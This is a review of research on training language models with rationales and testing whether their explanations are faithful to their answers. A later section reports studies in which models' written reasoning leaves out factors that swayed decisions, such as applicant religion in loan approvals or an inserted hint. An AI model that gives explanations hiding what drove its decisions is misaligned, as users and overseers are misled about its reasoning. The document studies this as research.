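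*Distilling Step-by-Step!* had more success with rationales from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model. The researchers gave PaLM some worked examples and had it write a rationale for each training item. They then trained T5-Base to produce the label and the rationale as separate tasks. This raised accuracy over training on labels alone from 43.58% to 49.58% on ANLI, a harder natural language inference dataset, and from 62.63% to 65.50% on arithmetic word problems. On e-SNLI and the commonsense questions, accuracy rose by about 1.1 points. Training with rationales on an eighth of the e-SNLI data gave better accuracy than training on labels alone with all of it. Rationales from a 20-billion-parameter model helped less.

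When the researchers trained the same model to write the rationale and the label as one sequence instead of as separate tasks, its accuracy fell slightly below label-only training on ANLI and the commonsense questions.

*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several arrangements on a larger scale. The researchers assembled 34 Chinese-language datasets covering 11 types of task, including sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. A commercial language model, Hunyuan-turbo, wrote 252,507 rationales for them. Like the e-SNLI workers, it could see the correct label. The researchers then trained Qwen1.5 chat models of several sizes by five methods:

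- *Label-Only* trains the model on the label and nothing else.
- *Reason* puts the rationale before the label in one sequence.
- *Explain* puts the rationale after the label in one sequence.
- *Mix* makes the label and the rationale separate training examples, shuffles them together and averages the loss over all tokens.
- *Align* puts an item's label and rationale in the same batch and calculates a separate loss for each.

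The table gives average scores on five tasks, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B). Models trained with Reason write a rationale before they answer. The scores for the other methods are for direct answers.

| Training method | 0.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Only | 73.39 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Reason | 61.25 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Explain | 68.09 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
| Mix | 70.47 | 86.98 | 90.99 |
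| Align | 77.03 | 88.81 | 91.78 |

Align was the only method that beat Label-Only at every model size. It led by 3.64 points for the smallest model, but by only 0.30 at 7B and 0.40 at 32B. Rationales helped more on types of tasks left out of the training data. When reading comprehension was left out, for example, the 0.5B model scored 28.2 with Label-Only and 39.4 with Align. At 7B the difference was again small, with scores of 80.8 and 81.4.

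### Why long rationales swamp short labels

Mix and Align use the same labels and rationales, and differ mainly in how they average the loss. If each label has one token and each rationale has 100, a model that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the Mix loss by only about 0.02. The model can therefore reach a low Mix loss by writing good rationales while its answers are still poor. Under Align, the same improvement lowers the loss by 2.2, however long the rationales are. Shi and colleagues varied the weights on the two losses and got the best results when the weights were equal.

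When a model writes the rationale before the answer, the rationale's content can also make the answer worse. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained the language model LLaMA-2-7B on 18 datasets, with rationales from GPT-3.5 placed before the answers. Compared with label-only training, accuracy rose by more than 40% on all four sets of maths problems but fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. When they replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy returned to the label-only level, so the harm came from the rationales' content, not their length or position. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) reports a similar loss in medicine. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients, models that output only the prediction averaged 0.734, and models that first wrote a free-form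 rationale averaged 0.604.

Results like these depend on the task and the model as well as the method. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes the best place for a rationale in training as unsettled.

### Human and machine authors

The contrast between the early results and *Distilling Step-by-Step!* is weak evidence that machine-written rationales are better teaching material than human ones. Hase and colleagues trained T5-Base on e-SNLI and commonsense questions with human explanations and found no significant gain. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* also trained T5-Base on e-SNLI and commonsense questions, but with PaLM's explanations, and found a gain of about a point. The two results are hard to compare because Hase and colleagues used only a tenth of the SNLI training data in their main experiments, and a one-point gain is small enough to be noise.

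More direct comparisons come from mathematical reasoning, where the model writes its reasoning before the answer. For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) recruited former maths competitors to write detailed solutions to 50 problems. After training on these solutions, the language model Qwen2.5-32B solved an average of 5.51% of 256 competition problems. It solved 19.29% after training on solutions to the same 50 problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model built to reason at length. The volunteers revised their solutions three times, adding false starts and simple special cases, but the scores didn't improve. When a language model edited the last version, the score rose to 10.03% at best.

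Du and colleagues point out that people usually write up a solution after they have found it, and often state a conclusion before the steps that support it. A reasoning model's text instead contains the intermediate steps in the order they emerge. The e-SNLI explanations are an extreme case of writing after the fact, since the workers never had to find the answer.

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, which is that human solutions may teach small language models less because they are further from what the models would write themselves. The study trained small models on solutions to competition problems from MATH. With human solutions, Gemma-2-2B reached 17% and Llama-3.1-8B reached 19%, no better than they did before this training when given four worked examples. With solutions from a larger language model, both reached 23%. The machine-written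 solutions also gave a lower loss at the start of training, which suggests that they were closer to the small models' own writing. Accuracy also improved when a language model paraphrased the human solutions, as this explanation predicts.

Human explanations do sometimes help more than machine-written ones. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) gave classifiers explanations as part of the input. For four small classifiers trained this way on 840 e-SNLI items, human explanations raised average accuracy by about 29 points, while explanations from language models raised it by 8 to 19. On a set of 750 health claims, the machine-written explanations did slightly better than the human ones. Leakage may account for much of the human advantage on e-SNLI, because the human explanations there nearly always give away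 the label, while the researchers told the language models not to reveal or hint at it. The classifiers also received explanations during the test, so the gain doesn't show that they learned to do the task better without explanations.

Human-written and model-written explanations also differ in content. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), people and a language model explained how a picture could lead to an unlikely outcome. On a five-point scale for specificity, the human explanations averaged 2.29, the model's averaged 3.46, and human explanations edited by a language model averaged 3.63. The human explanations were more varied, which could help a model that has to explain many kinds of input.

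None of these experiments compares human-written and machine-written rationales in the case that matters most here, where the answer head never sees the output of a separate explanation head. Even if machine-written rationales were better in that case, they would have the same basic limitation as human-written ones, because both explain the label rather than the trained model's decision.

### Higher accuracy without a connection

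None of these gains shows that the explanations describe how the model reaches its answers. A model trained with the method in *Distilling Step-by-Step!* can output labels after training without generating a rationale.

Align's results show a more direct sign of separation. The 0.5B model scored 77.03 when it answered at once, but only 65.50 when Shi and colleagues had it write a rationale first. The parameters and questions were the same, so the two modes must have given different answers on many items. The gap was 7.00 points for the 7B model and 3.70 for the 32B model. These gaps probably arose because Align's rationales often supported an answer that the model wouldn't have given directly, even though learning to write them had improved its direct answers. The model could instead have written sound rationales and then drawn the wrong answers from them, but this seems to be rare. When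 Zhu and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers from their own rationale-first models, only 2% contradicted the reasoning before them.

Rationales can raise accuracy even when they lead to the wrong answer. Chandra and colleagues also trained models on machine-written solutions that ended in an incorrect result, and on MATH these models did better than models trained on correct human solutions. Many of the faulty solutions contained valid steps, so the models could still learn something useful from them. Correct solutions helped far more than incorrect ones on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B reached 36% when trained on correct solutions and 16% when trained on incorrect ones.

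The best control experiment uses highlighted words instead of written explanations. In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained the language models BERT and DeBERTa to classify texts. They added a loss that steers a model's attention, the weights it uses to combine information from different words, towards words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label. For comparison, they steered other models towards randomly chosen words, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible. The random words often improved accuracy about as much as the human highlights. The researchers suspect that the extra loss adds noise, which makes it harder for a model to memorize its training data.

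They also used SHAP, a method for estimating how much each word contributed to a prediction. The changes in attention didn't carry over to these estimates, so the models seemed to base their decisions on much the same words as before.

The human highlights did have an advantage when the training data contained a strong false clue. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in a set of film reviews so that many positive reviews had exclamation marks and many negative ones had question marks. They then tested the models on reviews with the marks swapped, so that a model that relied on punctuation would get the wrong answer. Steering attention towards the human highlights made the models less sensitive to the false clue than steering it towards random words did.

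## Do separately trained outputs come apart when tested?

Testing whether an explanation is connected to the answer given with it requires examining both outputs together, which an accuracy score cannot do. Hase and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind in 2020. They trained T5-Base in several layouts, including the one where both outputs come from the input alone, and measured whether each model's explanations helped an observer predict that model's answers.

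### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's output. The observer has to predict the model's own answer even when it is wrong, so an explanation that argues for the correct label instead can mislead the observer.

An observer can also predict the answer for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanation. The answer may be easy to guess from the input, or the explanation may restate the answer. Hase and colleagues correct for easy inputs by subtracting the observer's accuracy without the explanation from its accuracy with the explanation. To correct for restatement, they label an item as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone, and as non-leaking otherwise, then give the two groups equal weight.

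Let $s_i(x,e)$ be 1 if the observer correctly predicts the model's answer on item $i$ from the input and the explanation, and 0 if not. Let $s_i(x)$ be the same for a prediction from the input alone. For a group $g$ of $n_g$ items, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is then

$$\text{LAS}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\big[s_i(x,e) - s_i(x)\big], \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{LAS}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

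In an invented example, there are 10 leaking items and 5 non-leaking ones. On the leaking items, the explanations raise the observer's correct predictions from 8 to 9, a gain of 10 percentage points. On the non-leaking items, the explanations lower the number from 3 to 1, a loss of 40 points. LAS is the average of +10 and −40, or −15 points. Over all 15 items, the observer loses only one correct prediction, about 7 points, so a small non-leaking group can dominate the score.

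The researchers trained a second T5-Base, the observer, on the first model's answers. During training, they randomly hid the input or the explanation so that the observer would learn to use both. The table gives LAS in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals, and BLEU, which measures word overlap with human explanations. For human explanations, the observer predicts the label that the person was explaining. In the last layout, one model writes an explanation for every possible answer, and a second model reads the input with each explanation and picks the highest-scoring answer.

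| Source of the explanations | LAS, SNLI | LAS, CommonsenseQA | BLEU, SNLI | BLEU, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | – | – |
| Both outputs from the input alone | −15.83 ± 1.81 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 19.54 | 6.33 |
| Predict-then-explain | 4.34 ± 4.12 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 19.41 | 5.43 |
| Explain-then-predict, input and explanation | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 19.96 | 7.12 |
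| One explanation per possible answer | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 20.94 | 7.14 |

When the model generated the answer and the explanation each from the input alone, the explanations misled the observer on both datasets. Hase and colleagues traced this to the non-leaking explanations. Disagreement between the two heads would produce this pattern. If the answer is "contradiction" and the explanation supports "neutral", an observer who sees only the explanation will probably predict "neutral", which puts the item in the non-leaking group. Adding the explanation to the input then makes the observer more likely to predict the wrong answer. But a vague or garbled explanation could have a similar effect, so LAS does not directly count disagreements.

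The explanations misled the observer less often than the LAS of −15.83 suggests. With the explanations available, the observer still predicted 93.72% of that model's SNLI answers, compared with 99.97% for predict-then-explain. LAS is so low because the observer's wrong predictions were concentrated in one group of items.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. Hase and colleagues retrained everything twice with different random seeds, and the SNLI scores for this layout were −5.55 and −4.66. Both are far outside the first run's interval of ±1.81, which reflects the choice of test items and not the variation between training runs. On the commonsense questions, the three runs gave −7.07, −5.38 and −3.53. All six scores across the two datasets were negative, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Predict-then-explain was positive in all three SNLI runs, but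 ranged from −1.31 to 6.33 on the commonsense questions.

BLEU scores don't reflect these differences. On SNLI, the explanations that misled the observer scored 19.54 on BLEU and those from predict-then-explain scored 19.41, although their LAS scores were 20 points apart.

### How well does a model stand in for a human observer?

Three of the researchers took the observer's role on 600 items. For each item, one saw only the input, one saw only the explanation and one saw both. Their results on leakage matched T5's on 468 items, with a rank correlation of 0.53. Their results on whether the explanation helped, hurt or made no difference matched T5's on only 351 items, with a correlation of 0.29.

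In most of the mismatches, the explanation confused T5, a small language model, but not people. Of the 85 items where T5 went from a right prediction to a wrong one, people did the same on only 23 and were unaffected on 56. The exercise covered only human explanations and those from the layout with one explanation per answer. It excluded the explanations with the large negative scores, so the claim that they would mislead a human reader is an extrapolation.

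Even the human explanations' LAS depends on the observer. When RoBERTa-Large, another pretrained language model, was the observer, their score on SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09, with an interval that includes zero. LAS also did not track crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality. Layouts that share an observer can still be compared, but a human-level LAS is only weak evidence that a model's explanations are good.

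### Noise and missing words

Wiegreffe and colleagues also compared single models with pipelines, but reached a more favourable conclusion about a single T5-Base model trained on labels and human rationales. They developed two tests of whether the model's predicted labels and explanations are associated, and they regard this association as a minimum requirement for faithful explanations.

The first test, robustness equivalence, adds random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input words. If some level of noise degrades the answers but not the explanations, or the reverse, the processes that produce them can't be strongly associated. The researchers measured how many answers changed and how useful the explanations remained for predicting the gold label.

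Both outputs failed at about the same level of noise. On CoS-E version 1.0, accuracy fell most sharply as the noise variance rose from 15 to 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. In the hamburger example, the model answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation at every tested level up to 15. At 20, it no longer gave a recognizable answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". Results on e-SNLI and CoS-E version 1.11 were similar.

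Passing this test is only weak evidence that the two outputs are connected, though failing it would be strong evidence that they are separate. The noise is added before the shared encoder, so enough of it will ruin anything computed from the encoder's features. The researchers also marked an answer wrong if the word "explanation" was missing between the answer and the reasons, so both outputs were bound to get worse once the model could no longer write an orderly sequence.

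The second test, feature importance agreement, comes closer to testing whether the answer and explanation rely on the same evidence. The researchers ranked the input words twice, by how strongly a tiny change in each word's embedding would affect the model's scores for the answer and for the explanation. They then masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of words in one ranking, retrained the model on the masked data and checked the other output. For comparison, they masked the same share of words at random.

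Masking the words that mattered most to the explanation lowered answer accuracy more than masking random words did, but less than masking the words that mattered most to the answer. Masking the words that mattered to the answer also damaged the explanations more than random masking did. These results held on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E.

Random masking is an easy baseline to beat, however. It often removes words such as "a" and "the", while almost any task that involves understanding the sentences depends on words such as "holds" and "empty-handed". Two heads could therefore pass the test because they both rely on such words, even if they have little else in common. Retraining also limits the test, because a drop in accuracy shows that a newly trained model needs the masked words but doesn't directly show how the original model used them.

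### Passing both tests with an unfaithful explanation

In the earlier example, the answer head reacts only to "empty-handed", while the explanation head compares both sentences and writes the sound argument about hands. Heavy noise makes "empty-handed" unrecognizable, so both outputs fail. Masking the word removes the answer head's only clue and half of what the explanation head needs, so each output gets worse when the words important to the other are removed.

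The model passes both association tests. It would also do well on LAS for this item, because the explanation helps an observer predict "contradiction". But the reason it gives did not influence the answer. The two heads can use the same word in different ways, and neither test examines how a head uses a word. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe the properties they test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

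### Why the two results are compatible

Hase and colleagues found explanations that misled an observer, while Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a similar model's answers and explanations were associated. Much of the apparent conflict comes from the order of the outputs. Wiegreffe and colleagues' model generates the answer first, so the answer is available when it generates the explanation. In the LAS experiment, its closest counterpart is predict-then-explain, which scored 4.34 and −1.31, not the layout that scored −15.83 and −7.07. Neither paper applied the association tests to a model whose explanation head has no access to the answer.

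The tests also measure different connections. LAS mainly measures agreement, because an explanation that supports the model's answer helps an observer predict that answer, whatever led to it. The association tests measure whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same evidence. As the earlier sections showed, two heads can have either connection without the other.

Even the scores for explanation quality measure different things. *REV* (2022), which proposes another measure for free-text explanations, notes that LAS uses the model's predicted answer and controls for leakage, while Wiegreffe and colleagues' score uses the gold label and doesn't control for leakage. They chose the gold label because a model under heavy noise often outputs nothing that an observer could predict. With the gold label, however, a low score can mean either a bad explanation or a wrong answer. If a model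 wrongly answers "neutral" and argues well for neutral, the explanation raises its LAS score but lowers its gold-label score. Without any noise, their model scored −0.86 on e-SNLI and −6.21 on CoS-E version 1.0, but these negative scores don't imply that its answers and explanations conflicted.

### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

A more demanding test changes the input until the answer changes, then checks whether the new explanation mentions what was changed. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted up to three words at a time into a sentence. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the hypothesis became "A tall person in a blue suit",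 the model answered "contradiction", a reasonable answer since the man's suit is black. Its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person." The test counts this explanation as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue".

The researchers trained T5-Base in the same four layouts as Hase and colleagues. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and words from a second model trained to find effective insertions. The table shows how often the explanation left out the inserted words when the answer changed. In the ComVE dataset, the model must pick which of two sentences violates common sense.

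| Layout | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outputs from the input alone | 53% | 85% | 79% |
| Predict-then-explain | 49% | 86% | 74% |
| Explain-then-predict, input and explanation | 58% | 88% | 77% |
| One explanation per possible answer | 55% | 82% | 84% |

The layouts that differed widely on LAS score similarly here, and none is consistently best. Giving the explanation head the answer stopped its explanations from misleading an observer on SNLI, but it reduced unmentioned causes by only about five points on e-SNLI and not at all on CoS-E. This would be expected if conditioning on the answer trains the explanation head to support that answer but teaches it little about what caused the answer head to produce it. Explain-then-predict did no better, although it is the layout in which the answer can depend on the explanation.

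Atanasova and colleagues found a cause that the explanation didn't mention for 31% to 37% of all e-SNLI test items and 49% to 59% of all CoS-E test items. They warn against reading these as overall rates of unfaithfulness. They tried up to 16 insertions per item with each method, and a longer search would have found more. They also checked 800 items by hand for explanations that paraphrased the inserted words and found none.

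Their second test works backward from the explanation to the input. One model explained a "neutral" answer by writing "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers turned the two halves of this sentence into a new premise, "People are talking", and a new hypothesis, "They are having a chat". If the reason had been sufficient, the model should have answered "neutral" again, but it answered "entailment". They could build such pairs for only 40% to 45% of e-SNLI items, because the method relies on explanations that follow a template. Failed explanations made up 8% to 10% of the whole test set. On ComVE, where they could test every item, 23% to 40% failed.

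### Penalising explanations that mention everything

A model could pass the insertion test perfectly by copying the whole input into its explanation, but the reader would not learn which words mattered. *The Probabilities Also Matter* addressed this problem by measuring the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and how often explanations mention it. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, show that this measure also has a weakness.

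Let $t$ be the share of answer-changing insertions that the explanations mention, $f$ the share of other insertions that they mention, and $k$ the ratio of answer-changing insertions to the others. The simplest version of the correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(t-f)}{\sqrt{(tk+f)\,\big((1-t)k+1-f\big)}}$$

A model that copies its input has $t = f = 1$ and gets no credit under the measure. But for a model with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$, the correlation also depends on how often insertions change the answer. It is 0.60 if half of them do ($k = 1$), but only 0.15 if one does for every hundred that don't, even though the model's explanations are equally selective in both cases. Answer changes are normally rare in these tests. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter language model.

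Siegel and colleagues therefore treat the explanation as a classifier that separates influential words from the rest. They request explanations of different lengths, plot $t$ against $f$ for each and calculate the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 for explanations that carry no information about influence and 1 for perfect ones. The model with $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$ has an area of 0.80 for any value of $k$.

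A study of 75 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters found that faithfulness rose with task accuracy by every measure used, and that larger models did better within each family. T5-Base is smaller than any of these models, so its failures are probably a poor guide to how often larger models fail.

Larger models still fail. In one e-SNLI item, an older man sweeps the ground while another person enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the older man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave "entailment" 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, although the man was also sweeping the ground in the original version.

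The same experiments partly test the effect of human rationales, and they found that imitating people didn't make explanations consistently less faithful. Some of the models had no training in following instructions and could explain their answers only by imitating human-written examples in the prompt. Their explanations scored higher for faithfulness than those of instruction-trained models on e-SNLI, but lower on ECQA, a set of commonsense questions with longer human explanations. Siegel and colleagues suspect that much of this difference comes from length, because models that imitate short examples mention fewer words, whether influential or not.

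They also give a reason not to extend the result to other tasks. If a problem has one natural solution and a model is good at finding it, an explanation learned from people may be accurate by coincidence. The trend with model size could then reflect better problem-solving instead of better reporting. Tasks where a model uses evidence that people would not cite are a harder test.

### Unmentioned influences in models that reason first

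*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on job, loan and university applications. The models wrote out their reasoning before deciding. None was trained with a separate explanation head, so the results show how mismatches between reasoning and decisions look under a different kind of training, but they don't show the effect of separate supervision.

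A language model suggested attributes that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one attribute. The researchers reported an attribute if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Even dismissing an attribute as irrelevant counted as citing it.

All seven models had at least one such influence. In hiring, five favoured female candidates without mentioning it, and five favoured candidates with names associated with Black Americans. The effects were small, mostly between two and six percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. For two applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as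 an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

The size of the effect limits what we can conclude about any single decision. Over 2,500 pairs, 3.7 points is about 90 more approvals in one direction than in the other. Some decisions may have changed because of chance variation between runs or the exact wording of the edit, and an explanation of those decisions that leaves out religion could be accurate. The evidence of unfaithfulness is in the overall pattern. Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing a model to favour certain attributes. The method detected 85% of the biases that the model had been told to hide and wrongly flagged none of those it stated openly.

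Other researchers insert a hint about the answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the question is preceded by a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", completed with an option the model hadn't chosen. If the model switches to that option, a second language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the rate at which reasoning models acknowledged the hint ranged from 35.5% for hints that applied social pressure to 79.4% for hints that involved breaking rules.

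How often models appear to acknowledge hints depends heavily on how acknowledgment is judged. For hints that invited the model to defer to someone's opinion, one judge in *Lie to Me* put the rate at 53.9%, while a different detection method put it at 97.3%. These hints are the second least acknowledged of five types by the first figure and the most acknowledged by the second. A judge has to separate reasoning that credits the hint from reasoning that only mentions it, such as reasoning that compares a finished answer with a professor's.

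Researchers also disagree about what an omission proves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and Atanasova and colleagues accept that an explanation may leave out one influence while accurately reporting others. This is a fair objection to calling every such explanation false, but it is less helpful to a user who wants to predict the model's next decision. Someone who reads only about the debt-to-income ratio will expect the same decision for an applicant with the same finances and a different religion, even if religion influenced the model.

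### Supplying the fact that a model calls missing

Explanations sometimes contain a claim that an experimenter can test by changing the input. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models a question with several options, each with a short profile, and asked which option they had ruled out and why. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose between films, its explanation for rejecting one was that the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death to that profile, and the model switched to the film it had rejected. Adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place didn't change the model's choice.

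Across 387 items and three models, the missing fact alone changed the choice about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence alone did, so the stated reason seems to have had some influence. But the difference was not significant with three other models, or when the original three had six options instead of four.

Rastogi's clearest effect came from adding an irrelevant sentence to one of six profiles. The sentence affected the model's choice more when he added it to a profile the model had rejected by name than to one it hadn't mentioned. This effect had nothing to do with the model's stated reason, and it is a problem for insertion tests in general. Atanasova and colleagues recognised that an insertion might redirect a model's attention to other parts of the input, but assumed this was rare. If editing a passage can change an answer regardless of the edit's content, some of the explanations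 that failed their test may have omitted a word whose meaning didn't contribute to the change.

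## Does it help to feed one output into the other?

If two heads work separately and their outputs don't match, an obvious remedy is to give one head the other's output. Camburu and colleagues tried both orders. Their predict-then-explain model was one network with two heads. For explain-then-predict, they trained two separate networks, and the one that chose the label received only the explanation.

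*e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with a photo in place of the premise. The table shows both sets of results. "Attention" means the explanation network could refer back to individual words of the two sentences as it wrote.

| Premise | Layout | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No explanations | 84.01% | – |
| Text | Predict-then-explain | 83.96% | 34.68% |
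| Text | Explain-then-predict | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Text | Explain-then-predict with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% |
| Photo | No explanations | 72.52% | – |
| Photo | Predict-then-explain | 73.0% | 20% |
| Photo | Explain-then-predict | 69.4% | 35% |

In both studies, answering first doesn't lower accuracy, while explaining first lowers it by two or three points but produces correct explanations more often. The researchers scored the explanations by hand, with 100 or fewer per model, so each percentage of correct explanations could easily be ten points too high or too low.

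The models differed in training and selection as well as in order. For predict-then-explain, Camburu and colleagues trained on the label and explanation losses together, with a weight of 0.6 on the label loss, and kept the version with the best label accuracy. For explain-then-predict, they trained the explanation network on explanations alone and kept the version that gave human explanations the highest probability. Do and colleagues did the same, except that they used a label weight of 0.4.

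In explain-then-predict, the explanation network receives nothing from the answer network, so the order can't have improved the explanations. The comparison shows that a network trained only to explain does so better than one its designers selected for how well it classifies.

Later results support this reading. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) rebuilt both orders with pretrained language models. Among items with a correct label, raters accepted 90% of explanations from the model that answered first and 92% from the model that explained first. The difference in explanations had almost disappeared, but the model that explained first was now about five points less accurate, at 86.22% against 91.49%.

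### Training on right answers, explaining wrong ones

A predict-then-explain model has to explain its wrong answers, but its training data contains explanations only for right ones. *Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) calls this mismatch exposure bias. The term comes from text generation, where a model learns to continue human-written text but later has to continue its own.

The mismatch doesn't always cause a visible failure. In one of Camburu and colleagues' examples, the model missed the words "facing the camera" in the premise and wrongly answered "neutral". Its explanation had the same omission but was otherwise a good argument for "neutral", although nothing in training ensures that the explanation will support the answer.

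Hasan and colleagues designed Reason2Decide to reduce exposure bias. Their main dataset comes from a telephone health service in Alberta, Canada. Each input is a nurse's note on a call, and the label is one of 12 recommendations, ranging from care at home to going to an emergency department immediately. The training set has about 171,000 notes. For the experiments on the full dataset, the language model Qwen-3-8B generated the rationales from the note and the correct recommendation.

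A T5 model first learns only to write rationales. It then learns to predict labels and write rationales together, with a label included in the input to the explanation head. At the start of this second stage, the label is always the correct one. The training procedure then replaces it more and more often with the model's own prediction. If the stage has $T$ steps, the probability of a replacement at step $t$ is

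$$\pi_t = \begin{cases} 0 & t < 0.05T \\[2pt] \min\!\left(0.9,\ \dfrac{t - 0.05T}{0.6T}\right) & t \ge 0.05T \end{cases}$$

The probability reaches 0.9 when the stage is 59% complete and stays there. The researchers chose this ceiling to limit the effect of wrong predictions.

*Reason2Decide* measured agreement by having Qwen-3-8B rate, on a five-point scale, how well each rationale justified the predicted recommendation. The baseline was the method from *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, in which the explanation head never receives a label. When both models were selected for their label scores, the average rating with T5-Base was 4.05 for the baseline and 4.37 for Reason2Decide. The gains were similar for the smaller version of T5 (3.96 to 4.26) and the larger one (4.19 to 4.43).

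One example shows the kind of mismatch Reason2Decide was meant to remove. A nurse's notes described an infant who kept gasping for air, and the correct recommendation was to go to an emergency department. The baseline recommended seeing a doctor within 24 hours but gave a rationale for immediate evaluation. Reason2Decide got both the recommendation and the rationale right.

### What the Reason2Decide loss rewards

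The formula for the explanation loss gives a reason to doubt that the replacements improve agreement:

$$L_{\text{explanation}} = -\log P(r^* \mid x, \tilde{y})$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the label that the explanation head receives, and $r^*$ is the recorded rationale for the correct label. When the training procedure supplies a wrong label, $r^*$ stays the same. For example, if the model predicts "see a doctor within 24 hours" for the gasping infant, the head receives that recommendation, but its target is still a rationale for going to the emergency department. The loss is therefore lower when the explanation contradicts the label than when it justifies it.

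An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the model predicts the right label for 600 of 1,000 similar notes, and the explanation head can't tell which 600. Late in training, the head receives the model's prediction 90% of the time and the correct label otherwise, so it receives the wrong label on 360 of the 400 notes with a wrong prediction. The target rationale then supports the supplied label on 640 of the 1,000 notes, compared with all 1,000 if training had used only correct labels. A head that matched the new targets perfectly would produce rationales that support a different label on the other 360.

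The real effect is probably smaller than the example suggests. Models are usually right more often on training items than on new ones, so the procedure supplies fewer wrong labels. The head also starts the second stage with correct labels and may continue to follow the labels it receives. Still, the replacements push it towards explaining the correct label, even though exposure bias arises when it has to explain the model's own label.

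Several differences could explain why the ratings improved. Unlike the baseline, Reason2Decide gives the explanation head a label and trains it on rationales beforehand. It also makes fewer wrong predictions, so a sound rationale is less often paired with a wrong answer. On the triage data, T5-Base's macro F1, which weights rare and common recommendations equally, was 59.92 with Reason2Decide and 54.53 with the baseline.

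Hasan and colleagues also trained a version that always received correct labels. On the triage data, its macro F1 fell to 57.28, while its rationales stayed about as similar to the recorded ones. They don't report the judged match for this version, so the experiment doesn't show whether the replacements improved agreement. Similarity to the recorded rationale doesn't measure agreement, because the recorded rationale always supports the correct label. The most informative comparison would be the judged match on wrongly labeled notes, with and without the replacements.

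A trainer could make the loss reward agreement between the recommendation and the rationale by changing the target rationale along with the label, for instance by having a language model write a rationale for the wrong recommendation. But this would teach the model to write rationales for its mistakes, and a nurse would no longer be warned by a rationale that doesn't match the recommendation.

### An explanation for every possible answer

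Kumar and Talukdar's system, NILE, does not require a choice between the two orders. It has three explanation generators, one for each label in natural language inference. Each generator trains only on items with its label, then writes an argument for that label on every item, whether or not the label fits. A separate model, the processor, takes the two sentences and the three arguments and scores each label.

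The generators also have to handle cases missing from their training. The entailment generator, for example, was never trained to produce explanations for false entailments. The researchers expect it to produce sentences like "A dog is a cat" in these cases, which they consider useful because an absurd argument for entailment is evidence of contradiction. Hase and colleagues follow the same idea by using one explanation per possible answer.

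This design responds to an objection to explain-then-predict. Camburu and colleagues thought a correct label from such a model was more likely to rest on the right reasons. Kumar and Talukdar reply that a network trained to explain the correct label must first work out that label. Explanations of different labels also have different forms, so the answer network only needs to recognize the form. The label is then really chosen before the explanation, as in predict-then-explain.

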